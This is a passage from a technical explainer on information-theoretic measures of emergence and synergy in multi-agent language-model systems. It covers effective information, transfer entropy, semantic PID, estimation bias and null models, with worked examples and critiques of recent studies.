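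In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel (2021) replies that matching the distributions would make causal strength depend on irrelevant details. To measure how well a light switch controls a bulb, someone would have to count the atomic arrangements that correspond to "up" and "down" and then flip the switch in those proportions, which no experimenter does. Hoel also points out that effective information splits into determinism, degeneracy and size only if the starting distribution is uniform, but concedes that nobody has proved effective information to be the uniquely correct measure.

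The light switch example is a good argument for studying merged states with their own experiments, but it doesn't show that the full description lacks any information. Aaronson's arithmetic is still correct. The 0.189 bits measure the difference between two experiments, one of which tries "on" twice as often as the other.

Hoel presents the 2026 revision as an answer to this criticism, because it can detect emergence even when the merged distribution follows from the full one. However, the revised score, in its effectiveness form, is mutual information divided by log₂N. In the four-state example with matching distributions, mutual information is 0.811 bits both before and after merging. The score rises from 0.811/2 = 0.406 to 0.811/1 = 0.811 only because log₂N falls from 2 to 1.

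The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that the gain is useful but denies that it is a new causal power. Anyone who sets the pair to "off" also sets it to 00, 01 or 10, so an intervention on the merged state is always an intervention on the full state under a different description. Dewhurst concludes that the theory identifies objectively good patterns for prediction and explanation.

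Hoel's position has moved somewhat in this direction. The 2013 paper held that a macro description that scores higher than the micro one takes over its causal role, while in the 2026 version macro descriptions add to the micro one without replacing it. Someone overseeing a network of agents may not need the stronger claim, because it is useful to know that a network reliably stays on or off whether or not "on" has any causal power of its own.

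Eberhardt and Lee (2022) make a different criticism in *Causal Emergence*, about how states are grouped. They argue that interventions on merged states can be ambiguous, and that the result can depend on whether we merge states before or after leaving variables out of the model. For example, suppose a task in drafting always moves to review in the next round, and a task in review always moves to done. If we merge drafting and review into "in progress", setting a task to "in progress" has no definite effect, because the task finishes in the next round only if it was set to review.

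The merged table averages the two cases and gives "in progress" a 50% chance of lasting another round. Applying it twice predicts that a quarter of tasks will still be in progress after two rounds. If we instead run the full process for two rounds and merge only afterward, every task is done.

The four-state example doesn't have this problem, because 00, 01 and 10 behave identically. Hoel's revision tests whether each grouping reproduces the behaviour of the full system and discards those that don't. This removes misleading groupings such as "in progress". The original theory's search for the highest effective information had no such test.

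### The two theories on the same pairs of agents

The table applies both theories to three systems, each a pair of agents that post one bit each and start in random states. The group property used for Ψ, the decomposition theory's practical criterion, is whether both bits are 1 in the first system and their parity in the other two.

| System | Ψ (bits) | Gain in effective information (bits) | Gain in Hoel's revised score |
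|---|---|---|---|
| 11 persists and the other states mix | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.594 |
| The parity persists | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each agent repeats its own bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two values of 0.189 match by coincidence. With three agents under the same rule, Ψ is 0.13 bits and the gain in effective information is 0.46.

Coarse-graining persistent parity, the purest case of emergence in the decomposition theory, does not increase its effective information. Each state has two equally likely successors, so the full description already has 1 bit of effective information. Merging the states by parity doubles effectiveness but halves the size term, so the total stays at 1 bit, and the other groupings give less. Hoel uses an eight-state system with the same structure to argue that the original theory misses real cases of emergence, and the revised score detects it in both systems.

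When two agents each repeat their own bit and never interact, the effective-information theory gives the more sensible answer, that there is no causal emergence. Every state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so no grouping of states can have higher effective information than the full description.

But effective information does not compare the group with its members. The four states in the first system could belong to a single agent with a two-bit memory, and the gain would still be 0.189. A positive gain is therefore not evidence that a group carries information its members lack. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) concludes more generally that a claim of emergence only makes sense relative to a chosen grouping and property, and that different criteria can rank the same systems differently.

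### What the experiment would require of language-model agents

Researchers have applied effective information to brain scans, gene networks and the layers of artificial neural networks. Yuan and colleagues also describe a study of protein networks in more than 1,800 species. To measure effective information in a group of language-model agents, an experimenter would need a finite list of states, a way to put the group into any of them, and enough repeated runs to fill in the transition table.

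Resetting is easier with software than with brains, because the experimenter can save a copy of every agent's memory and restart from it. Listing the states is harder, because a state has to include everything that affects the next round, such as messages, notes and shared files. An agent that keeps its whole conversation history never returns to the same state. One workable design would let each agent see only the previous round's answers and reply with "yes" or "no".

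Two such agents have four states, and 200 runs from each state would take 1,600 calls to the model. Ten agents have 1,024 states, so 200 runs from each would take about two million calls. Even then, the experimenter would have only 204,800 observed rounds from which to estimate a transition table with over a million entries.

If the agents write in ordinary language, the ambiguity that Eberhardt and Lee describe arises before anyone merges states. "Yes" stands for many messages, and a confident yes may affect the other agents differently from a hesitant one, so the experimenter has to decide which wording to insert. Choosing starting states uniformly also gives situations the group would never reach by itself as much weight as any others, so the score partly reflects how agents react to implausible histories.

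A cheaper alternative needs only a record of who sends messages to whom. Yuan and colleagues describe a version of effective information for networks, which Brennan Klein and Hoel developed. It imagines a walker that moves from node to node at random, following each connection in proportion to its weight:

EI = H(average of all nodes' outgoing weights) − average of H(each node's outgoing weights).

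For ten agents in a ring, each of which writes only to the next, the effective information is log₂10 = 3.32 bits. If each agent writes equally often to every other agent, it is 0.15 bits. If nine workers write only to a coordinator, who writes to all nine equally often, it is 0.47 bits. Merging the workers into one node raises this to 1 bit, so the coordinator's network is causally emergent by this measure, with a gain of 0.53 bits. The gain arises because the workers are interchangeable in the record of who writes to whom, and it would be the same if they sent the coordinator blank messages.

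## Turning agents' actions and messages into measurable variables

All the measures so far need variables whose probabilities can be estimated, but language-model agents produce paragraphs, tool calls and code. Raw text doesn't work as a variable because almost every message is unique. Suppose two unrelated agents each write 100 different messages. Each agent's messages have an apparent entropy of log₂100 = 6.64 bits, and so do the 100 pairs of messages, so the apparent mutual information is also 6.64 bits. Each message appears to predict the other agent's message perfectly, but only because no message is repeated.

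An analyst therefore has to encode the text as something simpler. An encoding can never add information about the target, but it can create or destroy synergy. Suppose A has already read B's message in the XOR case and writes, "My bit is 1, and the two bits differ." This message gives the answer by itself, so there is no synergy. If the analyst records only the bit that each agent reports, the data match the original XOR case, with 1 bit of synergy. Recording only whether each agent reported a bit gives every message the same label, which leaves no information about the target.

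### Five encodings

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, recommend information theory for studying groups of agents, but list the representation of agents' outputs among the obstacles. The main options are:

| Encoding | What the variable is | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric actions | A guess, bid or vote | The reasoning and messages behind the number |
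| Coded categories | A label such as "proposes", "objects" or "off-topic" | All differences within a category |
| Embeddings | A long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together | Small but important details, such as a "not" or a changed digit |
| Extracted claims | Whether a message makes a particular claim | Tone, the structure of the argument, and any claim the extraction misses |
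| Token probabilities | How well a language model predicts the text | Anything the scoring model can't make use of |

Numeric actions are the easiest to turn into variables. In a guessing game that Riedl and Rosas discuss, agents submit integers that should add up to a hidden number, without seeing one another's guesses. Agents contribute nothing else to the group, so little is lost by recording only the integers. But in a team that writes software, a number such as lines of code changed would leave out nearly everything that matters.

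Categories suit conversations better. *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026) sorted conversations by topic for 12 pairs of agents, each with a designer and a programmer, and found that some pairs often strayed from the task. But opposite proposals about the same feature would get the same topic label.

Different encodings of the same conversation can also lead to different conclusions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that in its dialogues between language models, the entropy of the words fell from turn to turn and consecutive turns shared more wording, but the similarity of the embeddings stayed flat or fell. An analyst who counted words would conclude that the agents were converging, while one who used embeddings would not.

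### Transfer entropy

With an encoding in place, one can ask who influences whom. Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures what the source's past adds to the target's own past in predicting the target:

T(Y→X) = I(Xₜ₊₁; Y⁻ | X⁻) = H(Xₜ₊₁|X⁻) − H(Xₜ₊₁|X⁻,Y⁻).

Here Y is the source, X is the target, and the raised minus sign means the recent past up to time t. Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction. For example, if B always repeats A's last random bit, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from A to B and 0 from B to A.

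Conditioning on the target's past removes some false connections. If two agents start with the same random bit and repeat it forever, each one's present bit predicts the other's next bit, so their time-delayed mutual information is 1 bit. But each agent's own past already predicts its next bit, so the transfer entropy is zero.

Other false connections remain. Suppose a third agent, C, sends a random bit to A in one round and the same bit to B in the next, and both post what they receive. A's post predicts B's next post perfectly, though A and B never communicate. Conditioning on C's past as well removes this false connection, but the analyst must know about C to do so. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) notes that transfer entropy is equivalent to Granger causality, which also tests prediction, for Gaussian processes in which each state is a linear function of earlier ones plus noise.

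Nor does transfer entropy measure synergy, although synergy can account for much of it, as in the recordings of breathing and heart rate.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, applied a normalised transfer entropy to conversations between two language models, one asking and one answering. Their score is the share of the remaining uncertainty about a speaker's next message that the message just sent to that speaker removes:

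ε = I(A;S′|S) / H(S′|S).

Hafez and colleagues analysed eight runs of 25 turns on the same task. They turned each message into an embedding and sorted the embeddings into two or three clusters, with separate clusters for questions and answers. S is the speaker's previous message, A is the other side's reply and S′ is the speaker's next message. They compared the real score with scores computed after shuffling the replies among turns with the same S. In both directions, and with either number of clusters, the real score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

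They also replaced each reply with one from another turn of the same conversation. Across ten tests, some of them on long conversations between a person and an AI system, the median score fell by 87% to 92%. This suggests that the score depends on which reply goes with which turn and not only on general features such as length. But a message sorted into one of three clusters can carry at most log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the score reflects broad types of message and captures little of their content.

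### Scoring text with a language model

A language model offers a way to keep the full text. It assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and these are the probabilities that the formulas need. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use them to calculate semantic transfer entropy. The calculation has five steps:

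1. Take the conversation up to one of the target's messages, and choose how many turns back to look for the source's messages.
2. Have a language model read the conversation, and add up the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens of the message that the target actually wrote.
3. Repeat this with an attention mask, which stops the tokens of the target's message from drawing directly on the source's recent messages. The words and their positions stay the same.
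4. Subtract the second total from the first and divide by the number of tokens, which gives a score in bits per token.
5. Average over all the target's messages.

For example, suppose the target's message has four tokens, one of which is "Tuesday". The model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 1/2 when the source's messages are available and 1/32 when they are masked. The source therefore adds log₂16 = 4 bits. If masking doesn't change the probabilities of the other three tokens, the score is 1 bit per token.

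Goodall and colleagues tested the measure on 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. With LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open model, as the scoring model, the measure averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. The persuader-to-persuadee value was higher in 98% of conversations, and two other scoring models gave a similar gap.

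Semantic transfer entropy had no significant relationship with whether people were persuaded to donate. In 133 therapy sessions, the flow from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in sessions that experts had rated as low quality and 0.76 in high-quality ones, probably because good therapists follow the client's lead in this type of therapy.

Some of the persuasion gap might be an artefact of who speaks first. The persuader usually opens these conversations, and the mask covered up to 16 turns, so hiding the persuader's messages often meant hiding the start of the transcript. Language models tend to draw heavily on the first few tokens, whatever they contain. However, the researchers tested for speaking order in a separate set of synthetic dialogues, leaving out the first five turns, and found no significant effect.

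Those synthetic dialogues also show that the measure can be positive without any communication. Goodall and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano to write 3,000 dialogues between characters who were either flexible or rigid in their thinking. Flexible characters scored slightly higher for influence on what came next (0.52 bits per token, against 0.46 for rigid ones). But the model wrote each 20-turn dialogue in response to a single request, so no messages passed between agents. The score reflects how well one character's lines predict another's, and a single author can create that predictability.

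The score also depends on what the scoring model can interpret. If two agents used a private code that the model couldn't read, the score might be near zero even if every message changed what the other agent did. But an agent that pastes another agent's error message into its reply will raise the score, whether or not it acts on the error. The mask also blocks only the direct route from the source's messages to the target's. The model still processes earlier replies with the source's messages available, so some of the source's content can reach the target's message through those replies, which would make the score too low.

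### Two premises and one claim

Semantic PID extends the method to two sources. Goodall and colleagues took 325 claims from student essays, each supported by exactly two premises, and treated the premises as sources and the claim as the target. The model scored each claim with neither premise, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. The improvements over the score with neither premise give the three mutual informations the decomposition needs. Here they removed the unused premises from the text instead of masking them.

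Their redundancy function was minimum mutual information (MMI). The averages, in bits per token, were:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Information from premise 1 alone | 0.84 |
| Information from premise 2 alone | 0.82 |
| Information from both premises | 1.34 |
| Redundancy | 0.63 |
| Unique to premise 1 | 0.20 |
| Unique to premise 2 | 0.19 |
| Synergy | 0.32 |

Synergy is positive, at 0.32, but the whole-minus-sum index for the same claims is negative, at −0.34. Both can be true because the index for two sources is synergy minus redundancy. Here that is 0.32 − 0.63 = −0.31, close to the reported figure.

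Under MMI, positive synergy normally means only that the two premises together predict the claim better than the more informative one does alone. Goodall and colleagues interpret the positive synergy as meaning that the premises together predict the claim better than the sum of their separate contributions. That can't be right, because the joint value of 1.34 is less than the sum of the separate values, 0.84 + 0.82 = 1.66.

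The index falls further when a claim has more premises. It was −0.87 for claims with three premises and −1.41 for those with four. From the reported averages, one can work out why:

| Premises | Sum of separate information | Information from all together | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.46 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 2.58 | 1.71 | −0.87 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 1.92 | −1.41 |

Each premise alone carries about as much information as before, so the sum keeps growing, but much of the information in a new premise is already in the others. As with the growing group of agents earlier, the falling index is weak evidence of whether synergy rises or falls. The average degree of redundancy (the sum divided by the total) does rise, from 1.2 to 1.7.

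A comparison with unrelated text casts more doubt on the synergy result. When the researchers paired each claim with two premises from other essays, average synergy rose from 0.32 to 0.51. They attribute this to general regularities that appear whenever two texts come before a third. They say these regularities end up in the synergy term because unrelated premises have almost no redundant or unique information to absorb them.

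The method's handling of negative values also contributes. A premise can make a claim harder to predict, and judging by the published figures, the method then sets redundancy to zero instead of letting it go negative. In the example with the highest synergy, one premise scores −0.78 alone, the other scores 0.30, and together they score 2.13. The pair beats the better premise by 1.83, but the reported synergy is 2.61 because subtracting the first premise's negative score adds another 0.78. Unrelated premises also have slightly negative scores on average, so this adds to their synergy.

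Other choices matter as much:

| Method | Average synergy (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, MMI, unused premises removed | 0.32 |
| Same, but with premises from other essays | 0.51 |
| Same as the first row, but with the common-change-in-surprisal redundancy function | 0.15 |
| Same as the first row, but with unused premises masked | −0.09 |
| Same as the first row, but scored with Mistral-7B | 0.81 |
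| Same as the first row, but scored with Phi-3-mini | 1.21 |

Masking reverses the sign because masked text still takes up space in the sequence, which raised each of the three information values by more than 5 bits per token. Goodall and colleagues argue that semantic transfer entropy avoids this problem because its two runs use sequences of equal length. They also warn against comparing absolute values between scoring models.

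The redundancy result is more convincing. Real premises had 0.63 bits of redundancy, compared with 0.12 for unrelated ones, and the difference was large and in the same direction for all three scoring models. Semantic PID also gave the expected results for small networks trained on logic gates, including more than 0.8 bits of synergy for XOR. So the method can detect synergy in a simple case, but the essay data don't show that the premises combine in meaning.

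None of these data come from a team of working agents. They are human conversations, student essays and dialogues scripted by one model.

### Tracking claims through a discussion

Claims extracted from agents' messages are easier to inspect than token probabilities. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RIVER, a framework that breaks each agent's message into single claims and follows them through a discussion. A language model rates how closely two claims correspond, from 0 to 1, and the framework ignores ratings below 0.75. It also rates how strongly each agent supports its own claim.

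The main score, Informational Unity, measures how much agents make the same claims and take the same position on them. Suppose A makes two claims and fully supports both (a stance of 1). B makes only the first claim and is neutral about it (0.5). The shared claim scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The average score is 0.25 over A's two claims and 0.5 over B's single claim. Unity is the mean of these two averages, 0.375.

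Other scores measure how many distinct claims the group makes, what share of them go beyond the original source, and how many survive into later stages. Jiang and colleagues applied them to groups of five GPT-4o-mini agents discussing 40 short news items under different rules. Wider sharing of information came with a narrower range of ideas. When a moderator repeatedly pooled the agents' views, in a version of the Delphi method, Unity was 0.50 and the group made 10.9 distinct claims on average. When agents passed ideas along separate chains, Unity was 0.30 and there were 14.3 distinct claims.

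None of RIVER's scores measures synergy. High Unity resembles redundancy, and many unshared claims resemble unique information, but RIVER has no target variable for the claims to predict jointly. If A says "my bit is 1" and B says "my bit is 0", the two statements count as separate claims, just as two unrelated remarks would. An analyst could look for synergy by recording whether each agent made a particular claim in hundreds of repeated discussions, then decomposing the information these yes/no variables carry about the group's decision.

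### Entropy and diversity scores

Some proposals for agent teams use entropy without measuring how information is divided among the members. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines content entropy over the kinds of content agents might produce. It is 1 bit if ten agents split evenly between two answers, and 0 if they all agree. Fan and colleagues point out that entropy can fall both when agents reach a sound consensus and when they agree by ignoring important information. Content entropy also can't detect synergy, because the two XOR agents post equally varied bits whether or not anyone combines them.

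Fan and colleagues pair content entropy with "evolutionary distance", which adds up how far each agent's embedding moves between rounds. A small value may mean that agents are repeating themselves, and a very large one may mean that they have lost track of the conversation. This measure treats each agent separately, so it doesn't measure synergy either. Their third measure, "collaboration gain", divides a team's performance by that of a single agent using the same amount of compute. They call a ratio above 1 synergy, but they mean better results. The "strong synergy" in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) also refers to results, specifically whether a team can match its best member.

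An entropy score may also reflect a software setting, such as how many past turns agents can see. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) measured how similar agents' writing became in a simulated forum using "convergence entropy", which is lower when texts are more similar. The entropy rose from 0.272 bits per token between adjacent turns to 0.287 between turns three apart, then levelled off. The agents could see only the last three turns, so the score largely reflected that limit.

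Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, use a measure closer to those in this field. They start from the mutual information between all the agents' messages and the correct answer, given the task, and split it into what each message adds to the earlier ones. The total includes any synergy but doesn't separate it from unique information. In the XOR case, the first message adds nothing, so the full 1 bit is attributed to whichever agent speaks last.

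For agents that work in parallel, Yang and colleagues assume a kind of independence under which the group's information can't exceed the sum of what the messages carry separately, which rules out cases like XOR. Their practical score, K*, estimates how many non-redundant sources of information a team has. K* measures diversity rather than synergy, though it may help explain why two different agents matched or beat 16 identical ones in their experiments.

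### Agent teams and agent social networks

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published work applying semantic transfer entropy or semantic PID to transcripts of working agent teams. Hafez and colleagues came closest, but they studied conversations involving only two models and did not measure synergy.

Agent social networks provide much more text, but not necessarily much interaction. Moltbook, a site where only AI agents post, had more than two million registered agents according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which analysed their posts with word sequences and embeddings. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined the site's first three and a half days and found that 93.5% of 115,031 comments received no reply, which leaves only about 7,500 with any direct response to measure.

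Holtz also found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of viral templates. Two agents that post the same template at different times will seem to share information, and if one regularly posts first, it may appear to lead the other when measured by transfer entropy. An analyst would need to remove the duplicates or condition on the template's earlier spread, and then check that enough replies remain to estimate the measures.

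## Estimation error and null models

Analysts have to estimate the probabilities in the formulas from a finite record, often only a few dozen rounds, whatever encoding they pick. A group with no synergy can still score above zero because the record is short, because agents have private habits, or because all of them receive the same feedback.

### Short records

"Plug-in" estimates of entropy treat observed frequencies as true probabilities, which usually makes a variable look more predictable than it is. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice and estimates its entropy from the results. Half the time the two tosses match, and the estimate is 0 bits. Otherwise it is 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true value is 1 bit.

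The Miller–Madow formula gives the approximate shortfall in entropy, (S − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for a variable with S possible values and N observations. The formula for mutual information subtracts the joint entropy, which has the most possible values and so the largest shortfall. The result is therefore too high. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the leading error. For variables with a and b values it is

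(a − 1)(b − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

If two agents each toss a coin in every round, the pair has four possible states now and four in the next round, so a = b = 4. Over 20 transitions between rounds, the error is 9/(40 × 0.693) = 0.32 bits. The pair's present state therefore appears to carry about 0.3 bits about its next state, although the true figure is zero.

Most of this false information is counted as synergy. A single agent has only two states, so the estimate of its information about the pair's next state is too high by only about 0.11 bits. Minimum mutual information (MMI) subtracts the larger of the two individual estimates from the total, which leaves roughly 0.2 bits of synergy between two coins.

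*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance in simulations with BROJA, I_min and MMI. If each source has R values, the target has S values and there are N samples, the error in synergy grows in proportion to S × R²/N, while the error in redundancy grows at most in proportion to S × R/N. Uncorrected comparisons therefore favour synergy. In recordings of 6,209 pairs of neurons from the auditory cortex of mice, with about 140 trials per session, uncorrected estimates showed more synergy than redundancy, but corrected estimates showed more redundancy than synergy.

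These errors are averages, and single estimates scatter widely around them. Bâ relates the bias to Wilks' theorem, by which estimates for independent variables approximately follow a chi-square distribution, here with nine degrees of freedom. By that approximation, about one unconnected pair in twenty would have an estimated total information above 0.6 bits after 20 rounds. Taking the median over the 45 pairs in a group of ten reduces the scatter but not the bias, because the error has the same sign for every pair.

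Short records can also hide emergence. The practical criterion, Ψ, is the information the macro variable provides about its own future, minus the sum of the information each agent separately provides about that future. In a group of ten agents, where each agent and the macro variable can take two values, each of the eleven information estimates is too high by about 0.036 bits. Ψ adds one of these estimates and subtracts the other ten, so it comes out about 0.32 bits too low.

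### Bins, pseudo-counts and corrections

Analysts sort numbers into bins because the error given by the formula grows with the number of possible states. In the guessing game, agents choose integers from 0 to 50, so a pair of agents has 2,601 possible states and will rarely repeat one in 20 rounds. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) expresses each guess as a deviation from an equal share of the hidden number and sorts the deviations into two bins, high and low. A pair then has four possible states, compared with nine if three bins are used. Over 20 rounds, the leading error rises from 0.32 bits with two bins to 2.3 bits with three, and nine states can carry at most 3.17 bits.

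Binning can also create synergy that the original data don't have. Suppose A posts a random integer from 0 to 3, B reports whether that number is in the middle (1 or 2), and the target is whether it is odd. A's number alone determines the target, so there is no synergy. If the analyst records only whether A's number is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), neither that record nor B's report gives any information about the target by itself. Together they identify the number exactly (low and middle means 1, for example), so the binned data have 1 bit of synergy.

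Even with two bins, some combinations may never occur in a short record. Riedl adds a pseudo-count of ½ to every combination, a method from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A pair of binary agents has 16 combinations of present and next state, so this adds eight imaginary observations to 20 real ones. It roughly halves the false information for the two coin-tossing agents, to about 0.17 bits, but it also shrinks real information. If the pair's present state always determines its next state, and each of the four present states is observed five times, the true value is 2 bits and the estimate with pseudo-counts is 0.91.

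The Miller–Madow correction instead subtracts the expected error from the plug-in estimate. For the coin-tossing pair, this brings the average close to zero. The correction works less well when many combinations are impossible. In the deterministic example, only four of the 16 combinations can occur and the plug-in estimate is already slightly too low on average, so subtracting 0.32 bits makes it worse.

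The correction also breaks down when data are very sparse. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports corrections of up to 6.5 bits and corrected values as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. An analyst can at least recognize a negative value as an error, but some more elaborate corrections in the same study failed without any such sign. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that, in the worst case, plug-in estimates of entropy become reliable only when observations far outnumber possible values, and that the Miller–Madow correction doesn't remove this limit.

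Lorenz and colleagues tested two corrections designed for synergy. Shuffle subtraction repeatedly shuffles the target's values to break their link with the sources, recomputes the synergy each time, and subtracts the average from the original estimate. Quadratic extrapolation recomputes the synergy on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve to the results, and extends it to an infinite amount of data. Shuffle subtraction still tends to underestimate synergy and quadratic extrapolation to overestimate it, so the two give a rough range. A weighted combination of them worked best.

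Both worked well when N was above 4 × S × R². Two binary agents (R = 2) and their four-valued next state (S = 4) therefore need more than 64 observations, and with three bins per agent (R = 3, S = 9) they need more than 324. Many guessing games end far sooner, and about 23% of Riedl's groups finished before round ten. Repetitive agents need even longer records, because 20 rounds in which nobody changes their answer provide much less evidence than 20 independent observations.

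A useful check is to measure information where none can exist. Lorenz and colleagues analysed human brain activity from just before an image appeared, when it couldn't yet carry information about that image. The uncorrected estimates showed synergy, and the corrections removed it. In a guessing game, one could similarly measure the information that the agents' first guesses carry about the hidden number.

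### Agents that never interact

The next two false positives appear even when every probability is exact, so longer records don't remove them. Both occur with the isolated agents A and B from earlier, which each pick a random bit at the start of a run and repeat it forever. Across many runs they behave like the two-bit copy, so MMI and I_min give 1 bit of synergy about their joint future, while BROJA gives none.

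BROJA correctly gives zero synergy here because it is additive, meaning that the components for two independent systems add up to the components for both together. A and its next bit form one system with no synergy, and B and its next bit form another, so the total synergy is zero. Lorenz and colleagues point out that MMI and I_min are not additive.

The problem also affects agents that change. If two agents are independent and each one's present state predicts only its own next state, their total information about their joint future is the sum of the two individual amounts. MMI subtracts the larger amount, so the "synergy" equals the smaller one. For two isolated agents that each repeat their last bit 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits. Under MMI, any two agents with steady habits have a positive emergence capacity (synergy about their joint future), which increases as their habits become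 steadier.

In the guessing-game experiments, Riedl uses I_min for the main analysis and MMI as a robustness check. Riedl calls MMI conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but any overestimate of redundancy raises the synergy estimate by the same amount.

Ψ needs no redundancy function, but it has a similar problem. Let the macro variable V be the sum of the two bits. V is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is

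¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

The bits never change, so the present sum predicts the next one perfectly and I(V;V′) = 1.5. If A's bit is 0, the sum is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and if A's bit is 1, it is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Either way 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so A's bit carries 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits about the next sum. B's bit carries the same amount. Therefore

Ψ = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

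The score depends on what the macro variable leaves out:

| Macro variable | Information about its own future | Sum of what each agent provides | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the bits differ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the bits | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both bits, in order | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The sum discards which agent posted which bit. A's bit alone removes 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the sum, and B's bit then removes the remaining 1 bit, so each bit removes more uncertainty when the other is known. This synergy comes from addition, not from interaction between the agents. Changing the redundancy function wouldn't remove it, because any decomposition that satisfies the three equations and has no negative pieces gives at least 0.5 bits of synergy about the next sum. Sas and colleagues' full correction for double-counting raises the score to 1 bit.

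The effect also grows with group size. For ten isolated agents that each repeat their own bit, the sum has a Ψ of 1.94 bits. The sum is an obvious macro variable for a team, and the guessing game uses a version of it, the difference between the group's total and the hidden number. Agents that merely have a lasting tendency to guess high or low could therefore produce a positive score.

Ψ is still correct as a statement about prediction, because the present sum predicts the next sum better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. However, Liardi and colleagues conclude from their unconnected random walkers that the size of Ψ doesn't measure how much emergence there is.

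### Trends and shared feedback

Agents can produce false synergy by changing their behavior at different times. Suppose that in a 100-round run, A posts 0 for the first 50 rounds and 1 afterwards, while B switches from 0 to 1 after round 25. The pair spends 25 rounds at 00, 25 at 01 and 50 at 11. Except at the two switches, the pair's current state predicts its next state, so the mutual information between them is about 1.5 bits. A alone provides about 1 bit about the pair's next state and B about 0.81, so MMI gives about 0.5 bits of synergy, even though each agent follows a fixed schedule. Riedl raises a version of this problem, in which some agents learn faster than others.

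Shared feedback can have the same effect. Suppose A and B post random bits in the first round, and an organiser announces "too high" if both are 1 and "too low" otherwise. Each agent then posts 0 after "too high" and 1 after "too low", so from the second round on they alternate together between 00 and 11. The second round depends only on whether both first bits were 1, so this is the AND gate, with 0.5 bits of synergy under both BROJA and MMI. The agents affect each other through the organiser, but neither considers the other or takes on a complementary role.

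To check that a score reflects the structure they are testing for, researchers compare it with scores from a null model, which is shuffled or simulated data without that structure. Riedl recomputes each score on 200 shuffled versions of a group's record, subtracts the median of those scores from the real one, and tests whether the differences are above zero across groups. Subtracting the median also removes much of the bias from short records, since the shuffled data have the same length and bins.

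A null model detects a false positive only if it preserves the false positive's cause. For example, if shuffling destroys the agents' habits, a score from the real data that comes entirely from those habits will still exceed the scores from the shuffled data. The table shows the implications for pairwise synergy in a group of about ten agents.

| Method | What it preserves | What it destroys or removes | False positives it catches |
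|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the agents' guesses within each round | The set of guesses in every round, including joint reactions to feedback | Which agent made which guess | Short records, shared feedback |
| Shuffle short blocks of rounds, keeping all agents together | What the agents did in the same round, and the order within a block | The order of the blocks, and with it most habits, trends and reactions to feedback | Short records |
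| Shift each agent's record in time by a different amount | Each agent's own habits and timetable | The timing between agents | Short records, habits, separate timetables |
| Subtract a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses | Everything except steady drift | Steady drift | Trends that are roughly straight lines |
| Simulate agents that follow the feedback independently | The task, the feedback and a common search strategy | Habits, roles and adaptation to other agents | Shared feedback |

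The isolated agents that repeat their last bit 90% of the time have an MMI synergy of 0.53 bits. If an analyst shuffles blocks of two rounds, keeping both agents together, only half of the original steps between rounds remain, and the score falls to about 0.14. The pair then falsely appears to have 0.39 bits of genuine synergy. If the analyst instead shifts the two agents' records by different amounts, both agents still tend to repeat their last bit, the score stays at 0.53, and the false positive disappears.

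The main text of Riedl's paper mentions time shifts that preserve each agent's own dynamics, while the appendix describes moving blocks of rounds for all agents jointly. Only the time shifts would rule out steady habits as the explanation.

When the macro variable is a sum, shuffling guesses among agents within each round can't provide evidence of a positive Ψ. The shuffle leaves each round's sum unchanged, so I(V;V′) stays the same. It also mixes the agents' records, which can only lower or preserve the average information that each record carries about the next sum. With exact probabilities, Ψ therefore never exceeds its shuffled value, whether or not the group coordinates.

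Straight-line detrending suits slow drift, but not a sudden switch like those of A and B above or a search that starts with large steps and then halves them. Riedl therefore also simulates agents that each run a binary search, guessing the midpoint of the range that the feedback leaves open. These agents all make the same guess, so the group alternately overshoots and undershoots, and it succeeds only if the hidden number is divisible by the size of the group. Riedl then measures how far the real guesses depart from this baseline.

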